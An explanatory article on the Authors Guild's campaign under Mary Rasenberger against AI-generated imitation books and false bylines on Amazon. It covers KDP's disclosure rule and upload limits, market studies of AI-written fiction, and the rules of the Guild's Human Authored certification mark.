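# Mary Rasenberger and the Authors Guild on AI-generated books, Amazon's rules and the Human Authored mark

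## Imitation books and false bylines on Amazon, 2023 to 2024

Mary Rasenberger is a copyright lawyer and the chief executive of the Authors Guild (the Guild), the largest professional organisation for published writers in the United States. Since 2023 she has argued that people who buy books have a right to know whether a person or an artificial intelligence wrote them. The Guild has made that case to Amazon and in Congress, and since January 2025 it has offered writers a Human Authored mark for their books. The campaign gained strength as authors complained about books on Amazon that exploited their names.

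Rasenberger practised law for more than 25 years before joining the Authors Guild, according to its staff biography, *Mary Rasenberger*. She worked for the US Copyright Office and the Library of Congress from 2002 to 2008, and later became a partner at a media law firm. The Guild appointed her executive director, as the post was then called, from 3 November 2014 (Authors Guild, 2014). Publishers Weekly (2025) noted her eleventh anniversary as head of the Guild, in a year when litigation over AI training took up much of her time. The Guild reviews contracts for its members, gives them legal help and lobbies on copyright.

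Most of these books reach Amazon through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service. Anyone can upload a text and a cover, set a price and sell the book as an ebook or as a paperback that Amazon prints to order. Unlike at a publishing house, no editor reads the manuscript first. Amazon relies on automated filters before a book goes on sale and on complaints afterwards.

That arrangement had drawn scammers long before AI. In a March 2024 statement, the Authors Guild said that scammers used to pay people, often in other countries, to write cheap "companion" books to bestsellers, and that some years earlier it had persuaded Amazon to require a clear disclaimer on summaries. Sellers can now use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead of paying a writer. They ask it for an outline, then for each chapter in turn, and paste the answers into a file. With no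 writer to pay and no stock to print in advance, they can profit from a handful of sales and lose almost nothing if a listing is deleted. Rasenberger told NPR that such books "take minutes" to generate, and that by the time Amazon finds one, the seller has made some money and moved on (Limbong, 2024, *Authors push back on the growing number of AI ‘scam’ books*).

### The Friedman case

Jane Friedman is a publishing analyst who writes and teaches about the business of authorship. In the summer of 2023, a reader wrote to her about two books she had bought on Amazon that carried Friedman's name. Quartz reported that the reader first took them for a publishing experiment, then began to doubt that Friedman had written them. Friedman found more books under her name on her profile at Goodreads, the Amazon-owned site where readers log and review books.

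Friedman (2023) listed five titles on her blog, all guides to writing or selling ebooks, which is her own subject. She had written none of them and thought a language model most likely had. This was only an inference from style, but her reason was fairly good. She had often asked ChatGPT what Jane Friedman would say about a topic, and the opening pages of the fakes read like its answers.

She then tried to have the books removed through Amazon's form for reporting infringement, saying from the start that nobody had copied her text. Amazon asked for the registration number of any trademark involved. When she answered that she had no trademark in her name, Amazon closed the case and told her the books would stay on sale. On Goodreads, volunteers known as librarians maintain much of the catalogue, so an author who wants a false title off her profile has to join a group and post a request in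 a thread.

Friedman published her account on 7 August 2023. Within hours, Goodreads had removed the false titles from her profile. Someone from Amazon contacted her and promised to look into it, and by the next morning the books were gone from both sites, without an explanation. Friedman credited the removal to her standing in the trade, and later also to her membership of the Guild, which can reach people at Amazon. She asked what less well-known authors would do.

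Many other authors had the same problem. One replied to Friedman on social media that she had reported 29 illegitimate books in the previous week. The Guild told Quartz of an "uptick" in complaints about books that might be AI-generated. By March 2024 it was citing hundreds of examples in a few weeks, including all kinds of imitation books as well as those with false bylines. These figures come from people who came forward, so they show that Friedman's case was not isolated, but not how common the problem was.

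### What the fakes are and whom they hurt

A false byline, as in Friedman's case, deceives buyers about who wrote the book, which is the reason they wanted it. The author may lose little in direct sales. Friedman told Limbong that she earns most of her income from newsletters and classes. She feared that a prospective customer would read one of the fakes, conclude that she had nothing useful to teach, and go elsewhere.

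Sellers of imitation books wait for a real release, then list a biography, summary or workbook to appear beside it in search results. The best-documented example is *Burn Book*, the memoir that the technology journalist Kara Swisher published in early 2024. 404 Media, which first reported the case, found a biography by "Jane Coelho" directly below the memoir in Amazon's results. The woman on its cover was not Swisher. It was February, and Coelho had already published two other biographies that year. In a Washington Post story that the Press Herald reprinted, a reporter searched for "Kara Swisher book". The memoir came first, and the next 16 results were all books about Swisher that other people had published within three months. One of them, by "Cheryl D. Stackhouse", switched between describing Swisher and writing in her voice.

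Swisher emailed Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whom she knew from years of covering the company, and many of the books soon disappeared. She asked Amazon why it did not do the same for everybody. Dozens of other titles under Stackhouse's name, mostly biographies of famous people, were still for sale after the Swisher book came down.

Other imitators stay closer to the original text. The day after Marie Arana published *LatinoLand*, a history she had spent years researching, a summary by "Clara Bailey" appeared just below it. Stephanie Land, the author of the memoir *Maid*, bought a 180-page "biography" of herself, written in the first person, and found that it reworded virtually every sentence of her book. A reader who buys one of these books by mistake has paid for a poor copy, and the author may have lost a sale. It is unclear how many sales authors have lost this way. Swisher told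 Jassy that the fakes were costing her money, but the Post noted that most knockoffs had few or no customer reviews, which suggests that not many people had bought them.

The Guild also complains about books that don't outright borrow a real author's identity. The Post could find no trace online of "Max Thorne", whose book about the convicted murderer Gypsy Rose Blanchard had 26 reviews on Amazon, averaging 2.2 stars. One buyer wanted his 12 dollars back. In the summer of 2023, novels that looked AI-generated flooded Amazon's bestseller list for young adult romance. Some names resemble a real author's. The jazz writer Ted Gioia, for example, found jazz books by a "Frank Gioia". When the name is entirely invented, no single author can say that the seller took something from her, but buyers get padding instead of knowledge, and writers as a group must compete with more titles.

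Rasenberger came to favour requiring a notice about AI. A false byline is a fraud whether a person or a program wrote the pages, so a notice would add little to the case for removing the book. It would help most with a book by an author like Max Thorne, where the buyer otherwise has only the reviews and sample pages to go on.

### The gap in the law

Amazon's request for a trademark number made more sense than it seemed to, because the law Friedman might have relied on is spread across different areas. Copyright covers an author's particular words, but not her name or style. In Bloomberg Law's *Fake Books on Amazon Drive Authors to Shield Their Names From AI* (2023), the intellectual property lawyer David Boag explained that a completely new work under someone else's name is not copyright infringement in itself. The fakes did not copy Friedman's sentences, so copyright did not protect her.

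Copyright gives more protection to an author like Land, whose text somebody had reworded line by line. Summaries fall in between. American law allows some borrowing from protected works as "fair use", and the Guild accepts that a companion book with plenty of its own analysis qualifies. It says AI-generated summaries almost never do, since they only condense the original. This reading is plausible, but it is an advocate's, and courts decide fair use case by case.

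Trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from, which can include an author's name. Few authors register theirs, Boag said. Some register the title of a series, but the title of a single book is not eligible. Registration would have answered Amazon's question and given access to its "brand registry", which offers trademark owners some protection in advance. Friedman began working with a lawyer to register her name, but she was not sure it would qualify, and other published authors share it. A registered name would also do little about a summary that mentions the real author only to say whose book it summarises.

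The false endorsement provision of federal trademark law, section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, also lets a person sue over a use of her name that is likely to mislead buyers about who made or approved a product, even if she hasn't registered the name. The wording of the provision closely fits a false byline, but she has to identify the seller and go to court over a book that may have sold only a few copies. Amazon does not readily help identify sellers. It declined to tell the Post anything about Stackhouse, citing its customers' privacy.

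Friedman described her complaint as a right of publicity issue, meaning that it concerned a person's right to control the commercial use of her name and likeness. State law governs this right, and its scope varies from state to state. It is also little help against the Swisher books, because American courts generally treat a biography as protected speech even when the subject never agreed to it. In March 2024 the Guild was lobbying for a federal right of publicity that would cover an author's name and "recognizable style". Protecting style would be a large change, since copyright leaves writers free to imitate one another's style.

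### Rasenberger's account and Amazon's reply

In August 2023 Rasenberger told Quartz that the misuse of authors' names on Kindle and Goodreads was "not new" but had got worse with AI. She based this on complaints to her office. She told Bloomberg Law that "we suspect" sellers either feed an author's work into an AI program or use one that already contains it. Friedman's experiments with ChatGPT fit the second explanation, but neither woman had seen a seller at work, and the Post noted that it is hard to prove that AI produced a particular book.

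Rasenberger first asked Amazon for an easier way to handle complaints from authors whose names had been misused, because a complaint that is not a plain case of copying tends to get stuck in the company's regular channels. She also said that companies should have ways of tracking when an AI output has drawn on an author's work, which is much harder to do. By early 2024 the Guild's emphasis had moved to labels, and it was asking Amazon to show customers which books are AI-generated. Rasenberger called the company "responsive". She also backed a bill by Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii that would make AI companies mark what their tools produce.

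Amazon said in these months that it investigates every concern an author raises and corrects its errors. It allows AI-generated books but forbids misleading descriptions and content that typically disappoints customers, and it suspends accounts for patterns of abuse. It had also begun capping daily uploads, restricting summaries and workbooks, and requiring that AI use be disclosed to Amazon, though not to buyers. The individual cases partly support Amazon's account. It acted quickly once a complaint reached a person there, but Friedman's did so through a widely read blog post and Swisher's through a message to the chief executive.

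### The Guild's help, and the wave of 2025 and 2026

Members without such connections can submit a request for legal help when they find a fake, and the Guild takes the complaint to its contacts at Amazon. It did this for Land, and Amazon promptly removed the books. The Guild handles these complaints one author at a time, after the fake is already on sale.

Fakes have continued to appear, on Apple Books as well as Amazon. Days after the technology writer Joanna Stern published *I Am Not a Robot* in 2026, she found ten imitations on Apple Books, one of them by "Joana Stern". Apple removed them, but more appeared a month later, according to the excerpts in Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026). Kashmir Hill of the New York Times discovered a 90-page biography of herself that had been on Amazon since August 2025, at $26.99 in hardcover. Its author,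 "John Crane Miller", had a stock photograph as his portrait and had published ten biographies in a single week, according to 9to5Mac's *AI fakes a growing problem on Apple Books* (2026). Hill traced another producer of such books, who said he could have made hers with ChatGPT in a few hours. In September 2026 the writer Sarah Kendzior found a biography of herself on sale, credited to a person who does not exist, that copied her own travel memoir almost word for word. Kendzior (2026) then received an email from a publicist, also fictitious, offering to promote the fake.

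Defrauding authors with emails of that kind has become a business. The Authors Guild's *Alert* (2026) describes messages that claim to come from book clubs, publishers and well-known writers. They include what look like AI-generated summaries of the recipient's work, so that the sender seems to have read it. Some senders threaten to pirate an author's books. The Authors Guild's *Scam Alert* describes a writer who heard from someone posing as Reese Witherspoon, and warns that scammers have learned not to ask for money straight away. The sums can be modest. Klawans (2026), in *Authors are being bombarded by literary scammers*, mentions an author who paid $478 for a book trailer and some reviews. Members can forward a doubtful message to the Guild for an opinion, and the Guild also accepts reports from non-members so that it can warn others. In October 2026 it added a webinar on protecting an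 author's name and identity from AI misuse.

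## Amazon's disclosure rule and publishing limits, 2023 to 2026

The Authors Guild began talking to Amazon about AI-written books in early 2023, some months before Friedman found her name on books she had not written. On 6 September that year, Amazon added a KDP rule requiring anyone who uploads a book to tell the company if an AI tool created any of its text, images or translations. The Authors Guild's *Amazon's New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content* called this a "welcome first step".

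Amazon does not pass the information on to buyers. The Guild had asked for a notice on the listing of every AI-generated book, but Amazon had not agreed. A spokesperson said at the time that the company might revise that decision. In 2026, buyers still saw no such notice.

### What publishers must declare

Amazon's *Content Guidelines* distinguish between "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content. Content is AI-generated if an AI tool created the text, image or translation, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". It is AI-assisted if a person created it and then used AI to edit, refine or check it. Using AI to brainstorm ideas also counts as assistance if the person then writes the text. Publishers have to declare only AI-generated content, which includes cover art and illustrations. They must declare it when they publish a new book or republish an edited one, so a book that went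 on sale before September 2023 and has not changed since needs no declaration.

This test depends on who produced the first version, not on how much machine wording remains in the final text. A novelist who starts from a ChatGPT draft must declare it even after rewriting every sentence, while one who writes a rough chapter and has ChatGPT polish it line by line need not, although the second book may keep more of the program's phrasing. The Guild's statement described the rule as covering "fully" AI-generated text, which makes the rule sound narrower than it is.

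The upload form requires more detail than the rule suggests. According to Breed's guide for authors, *Publishing on KDP, step by step* (updated September 2026), the form starts with a yes-or-no question about whether the publisher used AI tools to create text, images or translations. Answering yes opens a separate menu for each. The publisher then chooses between "none", "some sections" and "entire work", and says whether the editing was minimal or extensive. If publishers answer honestly, Amazon can already distinguish a novel written entirely by AI from one that only has an AI cover. It could show buyers this information without asking publishers anything new.

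Publishers have little reason to answer honestly, however, because Amazon's guidelines set no separate penalty for a false answer about AI. Amazon says it uses software and human reviewers to enforce the guidelines, and that it rejects or removes books that break them. Coral Hart, a romance novelist who told the Guardian she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose their use of it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Authors who don't disclose it take a bigger risk with a traditional publisher. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien because of undisclosed AI use.

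Amazon has not changed the wording of the rule since introducing it. In *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, compared the current guidelines page with 94 archived copies, the earliest from 20 September 2023. The AI section was the same in all of them. A trade article had reported that Amazon tightened its AI rules during 2026, but it linked to no Amazon page. Amazon did change the number of books a person can upload in 2026.

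### The Guild's part in the rule

Rasenberger described the negotiations to the Associated Press, whose report The Independent published as *Amazon to require some authors to disclose the use of AI material*. She said Amazon "never opposed requiring disclosure" but wanted time to think it through, and that the Guild "kept nudging them". She hoped Amazon would eventually require public disclosure too.

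Her remark makes it hard to credit the Guild with forcing the rule on Amazon. The company had its own reasons to want the information. It was trying to keep out books that disappoint customers and, the Guild reported, planned to use the answers to shape later policy. In a notice quoted by Publishers Weekly, Amazon attributed that month's changes to the "rapid evolution of generative AI". But the Guild had been in talks with KDP's managers for months, and the rule came a month after the Friedman case had embarrassed the company. The Guild's pressure probably made Amazon act sooner. It has had much less effect on public labels, where the two sides disagreed.

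### The limits on new titles

Amazon had capped new titles before 2023, at a higher level that it would not disclose, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*. Amazon lowered the cap on 18 September 2023, 12 days after announcing the disclosure rule. Its notice gave no number, but news outlets reported a limit of three new titles a day, which KDP confirmed to the Authors Guild (2023). Amazon expected the change to affect very few publishers and allowed them to ask for an exception.

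Holloway (2026) reported the next two changes in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, written for the Alliance of Independent Authors, a self-publishers' association. A limit of ten titles took effect in 2025. Since 21 September 2026 the limit has been two new titles per format per week, so a publisher can release two books a week, each as an ebook, a paperback and a hardback. Books already on sale are unaffected. Amazon did not mention AI in its announcement, saying only that it wanted to maintain "a positive publishing experience for all authors".

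Sources disagree about the limit in force just before that. Rogelberg (2026) still put it at three a day in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, which Fortune published a week before the change. Amazon's help page *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?* mentions a limit on new titles but gives no figure. Holloway's figure of ten is probably right, because he describes a specific change in 2025, while the press had been repeating three a day since 2023. He does not say whether the limit of ten was daily or weekly, but he calls the 2026 change a cut in the weekly limit, which suggests it was weekly.

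| In force from | Limit | Most new titles in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 September 2023 | Three a day | 1,095 |
| 2025 | Ten, probably per week | 520 |
| 21 September 2026 | Two per format per week | About 104 in each format |

Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year and sold about 50,000 copies, as *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. That is about four novels a week, with average sales of 250 copies each. The 2023 limit would have let her publish five times as many, and a limit of ten a week would also have been more than she needed. The 2026 limit would have cut her output roughly in half if she had published everything through one account.

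The current limit of two books a week still allows a fast pace of more than eight books a month. Hart told the Guardian that authors who publish a book at least once a month have an advantage with the algorithm, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). The limit will probably do more to slow sellers like "John Crane Miller", who would now need five weeks to publish the ten biographies he once published in one. It also applies to people who write their own books, and Holloway noted that it will frustrate authors with a large backlist to upload.

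### The market for self-published novels

In July 2026 Chakrabarty and colleagues published the most detailed study so far of how AI-written books affect the sales of other books. They took a random sample, balanced by genre and release date, of self-published genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles that had hardly sold. This left 14,419 ebooks with usable sales data. They obtained the full text of each by writing to authors, borrowing from libraries or buying a copy. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026.

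The researchers ran every chapter through Pangram, an AI detector that divides a text into short passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram labelled as anything other than "Human Written". The researchers called a score above 25% "substantial" AI text, and a score above zero and up to 25% "light".

| AI text in the book | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
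| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Rogelberg reported that AI text made up more than half of the prose in 2,168 of the 2,880 books in the last group, and more than 90% in nearly 1,000. On average the books sold poorly, but some did very well. The most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, before Amazon took its share. The group's share of copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

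The researchers argue that so many extra books dilute the market, leaving less money for each one. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so the average revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

This comparison exaggerates the decline. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the first quarter covers three months of releases and the last covers more than three years. The number of books would have grown about 13-fold even if authors had released them at a constant rate, though it actually grew 38.3-fold. Many older books also still sell an occasional copy, which adds to the count of selling books but brings in little money.

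A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only what each book earned from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale, so that old and new books had the same amount of time. Revenue per selling book rose in 2024 but was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023. It fell in six of the eight genres, and in seven among books with no detected AI text, so poorly selling AI books cannot have caused the fall simply by lowering the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per selling book without AI text rose 35%. AI text arrived latest in that genre and was least common there.

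This is reasonable evidence that the flood of AI books costs other authors money, but it is not proof. The study compared genres that differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and readers' tastes may have shifted during those years. The comparison also relies on a single exception, which is weak support. Because the study used only one detector and covered only genre fiction, its figures do not directly apply to the biographies and workbooks that first alarmed the Guild.

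Of 824 bylines that released a book with substantial AI text, 311 (38%) published more per month afterwards than before. Of the 385 that went on to release more such books, 287 (75%) increased their monthly output. These figures understate how much individuals produce because they count each pen name separately.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for rare phrases, defined as wordings found in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Such phrases made up an average of 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, against 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books without any AI text. This overlap with existing books does not show that any particular book was the source. The finding on revenue matters more for the Guild's dispute with AI companies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit over training AI on books, Judge Vince Chhabria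 wrote that market damage from a flood of competing works could decide whether such training is fair use, but that the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of it.

### What the study shows about disclosure

None of the 14,419 books told readers whether it contained AI text. Holloway, in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, reported this as "No titles had declared AI use", which goes further than the evidence, because the researchers could not see the answers that publishers gave on Amazon's upload form. The publishers of some or all of the books with AI text may have declared it to Amazon as required, and readers would have seen the same listings.

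Some authors whose books Pangram flagged may not have had to declare anything. The score counts every passage not labelled "Human Written", so it may include text that a person wrote and AI then polished, which Amazon does not ask about. Only Amazon could find out how many publishers break the rule, by running a detector on their books and comparing the results with their answers.

The researchers suggest that AI books may sell better because readers don't know they are AI-generated, but say they lack the data to test this. The question matters to Rasenberger's campaign because a public label would change the market only if buyers acted on it.

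### The effect on buyers

Economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel studied a wider range of books and came to a more favourable view in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026). Their sample of more than 330,000 titles represented the 10 million ebooks released on Amazon from 2020 to 2025. The number of new titles per month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They also had Pangram check more than 50,000 books. It found almost no AI text in books from 2022 or earlier, but some in 30% of those released in 2023 and in more than half of those released in 2025.

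These shares are higher than in the study of genre fiction, partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded books that almost nobody bought. Reimers and Waldfogel found that most AI books belong in that category. They measured a book's success mainly by how many ratings it had received by April 2026. AI books had far fewer ratings than other books, and their star ratings were lower. Less experienced and less successful authors were more likely to use AI, which explains most of the gap in the number of ratings.

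The two economists nevertheless estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get from books beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. Surplus rose because a few of the many new books turned out to be ones people wanted. In the simplest version of their model, each book has an average appeal to buyers, δ, and the surplus per person is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ). The sum runs over all the books on offer, so every additional book makes it a little larger.

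In such a model, extra books can never make buyers worse off as long as the other books keep their appeal. The formula leaves out the effort of searching through pages of unwanted titles and the harm to buyers who discover after the purchase that a machine wrote the book. A one-star rating from a buyer who feels cheated even adds to the measure of usage. The 7% is therefore a plausible estimate of what buyers gain from more choice, but it does not address Rasenberger's complaint that they don't know what they are buying.

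Reimers and Waldfogel also conclude that AI "has not displaced" authors who were active before it arrived, and who released more books after 2023. This is compatible with the finding that revenue per book fell, because authors can keep publishing while earning less from each book. The economists counted releases and ratings, not income.

### Amazon's figures and other shops' refusals

When it lowered the daily limit in September 2023, Amazon said that it had "not seen a spike in our publishing numbers". This may be consistent with the tripling of releases, because the statement dates from the first year of the increase and most of the growth in AI books came later. Three years later, Amazon told Rogelberg that it removes books that violate its guidelines "whether AI-generated or not" and keeps strengthening its safeguards, but it gave no figures. The limit of two titles took effect a week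 after that, which suggests that volume had become a problem.

Other data sources would not have revealed the surge. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that copyright registrations barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and that new ISBNs, the codes that identify books in the trade, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Many self-publishers neither register copyright nor use ISBNs. Amazon has the most complete record of how many books people upload and how many they declare as AI-generated.

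Two of Amazon's competitors have taken other approaches. Since 14 May 2026, Barnes & Noble Press, the American bookseller's self-publishing service, has limited each account to 100 titles on sale at once, according to its *Title Limit for B&N Press Accounts*. Publishers can ask for a higher limit. Someone who uploaded two books a week, as Amazon allows, would reach 100 in less than a year.

Kobo, an ebook company owned by Rakuten, rejects 45% of submitted titles before they go on sale, according to its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, Holloway reported. Tamblyn called this a "writer first" policy and said it gives his staff more time for human authors. Holloway linked the rejections to AI but gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the rejected books were written by AI.

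## The Human Authored mark and its rules, 2025 to 2026

Amazon would not tell buyers which books AI had written, so some members of the Authors Guild asked for a way to show that AI had not written theirs. The Guild spent 2024 researching the idea, with advice from publishers and Amazon. It opened an online portal for its Human Authored mark in late January 2025, according to a 29 January Associated Press report carried by iNFOnews, *Authors Guild sets up 'Human Author' portal to certify books come from 'human intellect'* (2025). Authors who promise that a person wrote the text of their book can print the mark on its cover.

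Rasenberger justified the mark at its launch by saying that readers "deserve to know" whether a person wrote what they are reading, and that writers need a way to stand out in a market filling up with AI text. She also said the scheme "isn't about rejecting technology". The Authors Guild quoted her as saying that authors could use AI to check spelling or do research, as long as the "literary expression itself" came from a human mind.

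She was franker about the mark's limits in a March 2026 letter, which appeared in full in Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*. She wrote that labels on AI-generated books would be "of course preferable" to the mark, but Congress had not required them and Amazon still kept publishers' answers private. The mark gives buyers some information about the books that carry it, but they can't conclude that a book without it is AI-generated, because most human authors have never applied.

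At first the Guild certified only single-author books by its own members. Euronews (2025) described the original logo as a simple round badge containing the words "Human Authored" in bold.

### The opening of March 2026

In March 2026 the Authors Guild opened the scheme to all authors with books published in the United States, wherever they live. Members still pay nothing, and other authors pay $10 a title. The Guild also introduced a new logo for international use, with the words in a circle around a human silhouette. Authors who already had the old logo can use either.

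The Guild said that publishers would be able to buy certifications in batches, at a discount, from the following week. But in mid-June it was still telling publishers that they could request access "soon", and by late November it had removed any mention of bulk licences from its FAQ. It is unclear whether any publisher has bought one.

Rasenberger said in Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books are AI-free* that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026. These are the latest American figures available, and they cover only the period when the scheme was restricted to members. The Guild had more than 15,000 members at the launch, so about one in five had used it. That is a respectable response for a voluntary scheme in its first 14 months, but few buyers are likely to have seen the mark. Amazon alone gained about 10 million ebooks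 between 2020 and 2025, or 2,000 for every certified title.

### How an author gets the mark

An author who is not a Guild member first creates an account and proves her identity through Veriff, an outside company that checks identity documents online. Members skip this step because the Guild verified them when they joined. The author then enters the book's details, usually with an ISBN or Amazon's own product number, and signs a licence agreement for that title, in which she legally warrants that the book meets the Guild's definition of Human Authored. The Guild does not read the manuscript or run it through an AI detector, which drew heavy criticism in 2026.

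Once she has signed, she can download the logo and receives a registration number for the book. The Guild lists the book in a public database, which anyone can search by title, author or number. She may put the logo on the front or back cover, on the copyright page, in shop listings and in advertising for that book. The Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* require the logo to be between a quarter of an inch and one inch across. The number does not have to appear with it, so a reader who wants to check the mark may need to look the book up by title.

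Each author can register ten titles a year unless the Guild agrees to more. Amazon lets one account publish about 104 ebooks a year. The Guild's limit would hardly affect a novelist who publishes one book a year, but it would stop someone working at Coral Hart's pace from certifying more than a small part of her output. The Guild accepts unpublished manuscripts and books of any age, so the limit could also delay a writer with a long backlist.

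According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, one certification covers the hardback, paperback and ebook of the same text. A heavily revised edition needs a new one, and so does a translation or an audiobook narration, because each has its own copyright. If a book has several authors, all of them must sign before any can use the logo, and the same applies to contributors to an anthology. The Guild does not yet certify articles or other short pieces, though it plans to.

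### What a certification mark is

Under the Lanham Act, a certification mark, unlike an ordinary trademark, shows that other people's products meet a standard set by the mark's owner. The standard can concern origin, materials, quality, method of manufacture or other characteristics. Rasenberger compared Human Authored to Energy Star and the gluten-free marks on food.

The Act places special duties on the owner of such a mark. Anyone who believes the mark is harming them can ask for its registration to be cancelled if the owner:

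- fails to control how others use it;
- makes or sells the kind of goods it certifies;
- lets people use it for any purpose except certification;
- discriminates by refusing to certify goods that meet the standard.

The ban on discrimination may have given the Guild a legal reason, besides its stated ones, to admit non-members. Before March 2026, a non-member could not get the mark even if she had written every word of her book. The Guild called this period a "beta" and ended it while its trademark application was still pending.

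The duty to control how the mark is used costs the most. The Guild says it needs at least one employee to watch for misuse, and money to send warning letters, get books taken off sale and, if necessary, sue. Rasenberger told Friedman that a lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild does not expect to break even. At $10 a title, the Guild would need 10,000 paid registrations to raise $100,000, before subtracting about $2 per person for identity checks. By March, members had registered half that number of titles for free.

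In a 1990 case about the Underwriters Laboratories safety mark, a federal appeals court held that the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the public from being misled. The law does not require perfect control, so the Guild would not lose its mark just because counterfeits exist, but it might if it ignored them.

The Guild announced in January 2025 that it would register the mark with the US Patent and Trademark Office. The application was still pending in March 2026. By early July the Guild was calling the mark "registered", so it was probably registered that spring or early summer. Registration creates a nationwide legal presumption that the mark is valid and that the Guild owns it.

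That protection covers the circular logo and the small figure inside it. The words "Human Authored" are not a protectable mark by themselves, according to the June 2026 version of the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, presumably because they describe the book. Anyone can print them on a cover without paying or signing anything, although a false statement could break consumer protection law. A buyer who wants the Guild's assurance has to look for the logo or check the database.

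### The definition and the de minimis test

A book is Human Authored if one or more people "fully authored" its text, apart from a de minimis amount that AI generated or modified. The Guild explains de minimis as "very small or trifling" and gives spelling and grammar checks as an example. The test applies only to the body of the book, so AI may suggest the title or compile the table of contents and the index.

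The Guild took this threshold from the US Copyright Office. American copyright protects only what people create, so an author who registers a copyright must exclude any AI-generated text that is more than de minimis. If she has to exclude such text, her book cannot carry the Guild's mark. The Guild warned in May 2026 that knowingly hiding AI-generated content from the Copyright Office can amount to fraud.

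Neither test sets a percentage. In June 2026 the Authors Guild suggested that authors imagine a human editor making the same changes and ask whether that editor could claim a share of the copyright. An editor who corrected commas would have no claim, but one who rewrote a chapter might. The Guild has since replaced this suggestion with a simpler rule that allows correcting errors but not adding text or "appreciably" changing it.

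One of the Guild's model contract clauses, quoted by Kill Zone Blog (2026), does give a figure. It limits AI-generated text in a manuscript to "[a de minimis/5%]" amount, leaving the author and publisher to choose between the two. Five per cent of an 80,000-word novel is 4,000 words, about the length of a chapter, which few people would call de minimis. An author who kept within a 5% contract limit could therefore still fail the Guild's test for the mark.

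### How the rules tightened in 2026

When the mark launched, the Guild allowed authors "minimal, trivial uses" of AI, which included brainstorming and research, according to Publishers Weekly. In March 2026 the Guild went further and said that using AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining, or any purposes other than generating text" did not disqualify a book. Under that rule, a novelist who asked ChatGPT for the whole plot and cast of characters could still qualify if she wrote the prose herself.

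James Folta of Literary Hub called these exceptions "a little disappointing" and suspected they were a concession to publishing executives who wanted more AI in their companies. Publishing workers had told him they were under pressure to use AI tools, but he gave no evidence that this pressure had influenced the Guild. His objection was still reasonable, because readers of fiction care about who invented the story as well as who wrote the sentences.

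The exceptions also conflicted with the Guild's own advice. An earlier version of its *AI Best Practices for Authors* told writers to inform readers if they had followed a detailed AI outline of plot, setting and characters. Under the March rules, a writer who followed such an outline could have put the Human Authored logo on the cover and an acknowledgement of AI's help inside.

The Guild removed the exceptions for brainstorming and outlining over the summer. On 18 June its *Human Authored Certification* page still listed brainstorming among the permitted uses, but by 28 June it mentioned only research and checks of spelling and grammar. Its *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* still allowed brainstorming and outlining in mid-June, but the Guild had deleted that sentence by late August.

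By late November the Authors Guild accepted AI brainstorming and outlining "only at a very high level". It now considered using AI to develop characters and plot "outside of the spirit of Human Authored", even if the author wrote every sentence. In June the Guild had said that a full edit by AI "may or may not" leave a book eligible, and suggested that authors in doubt consult a copyright lawyer. By November it allowed AI to correct individual words but not to rewrite full sentences.

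The new rule on plots follows copyright law more closely than the old one. Copyright does not protect a bare idea, such as a heist during a royal wedding, but it can protect a detailed sequence of events and well-developed characters. A writer who takes only the bare idea from a chatbot has taken nothing that copyright would protect. The Guild argues that if she takes a scene-by-scene plan, AI's contribution has become part of the text.

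The Guild's ability to enforce this rule is less certain. It concedes that its definition "looks at the text only", and the author's warranty rests on that definition. An author accused of using an AI plot could reply that she had promised only to write the text. The phrase "outside of the spirit" is also weaker than "not acceptable", which the Guild uses for AI rewriting.

The Guild has also not asked authors who registered under the older rules to recertify their books. A novel with an AI-generated plot that qualified in April 2026 can carry the same logo as one that met the stricter standard in November, so readers cannot tell which standard a book met.

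### Five books under Amazon's rule and the Guild's

Amazon and the Guild can classify the same book differently because Amazon's rule depends on who created the first version, while the Guild looks mainly at how much AI wording remains in the final text.

| How the author used AI | Must she tell Amazon? | Can she use the Guild's mark? (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only to check spelling | No | Yes |
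| To outline the plot, before writing all the prose herself | No | Only if the outline was very general |
| To rewrite the sentences of her own draft | No | No |
| To write a draft, which she then edited heavily | Yes | No |
| To make the cover of a book she wrote herself | Yes | Not with that cover |

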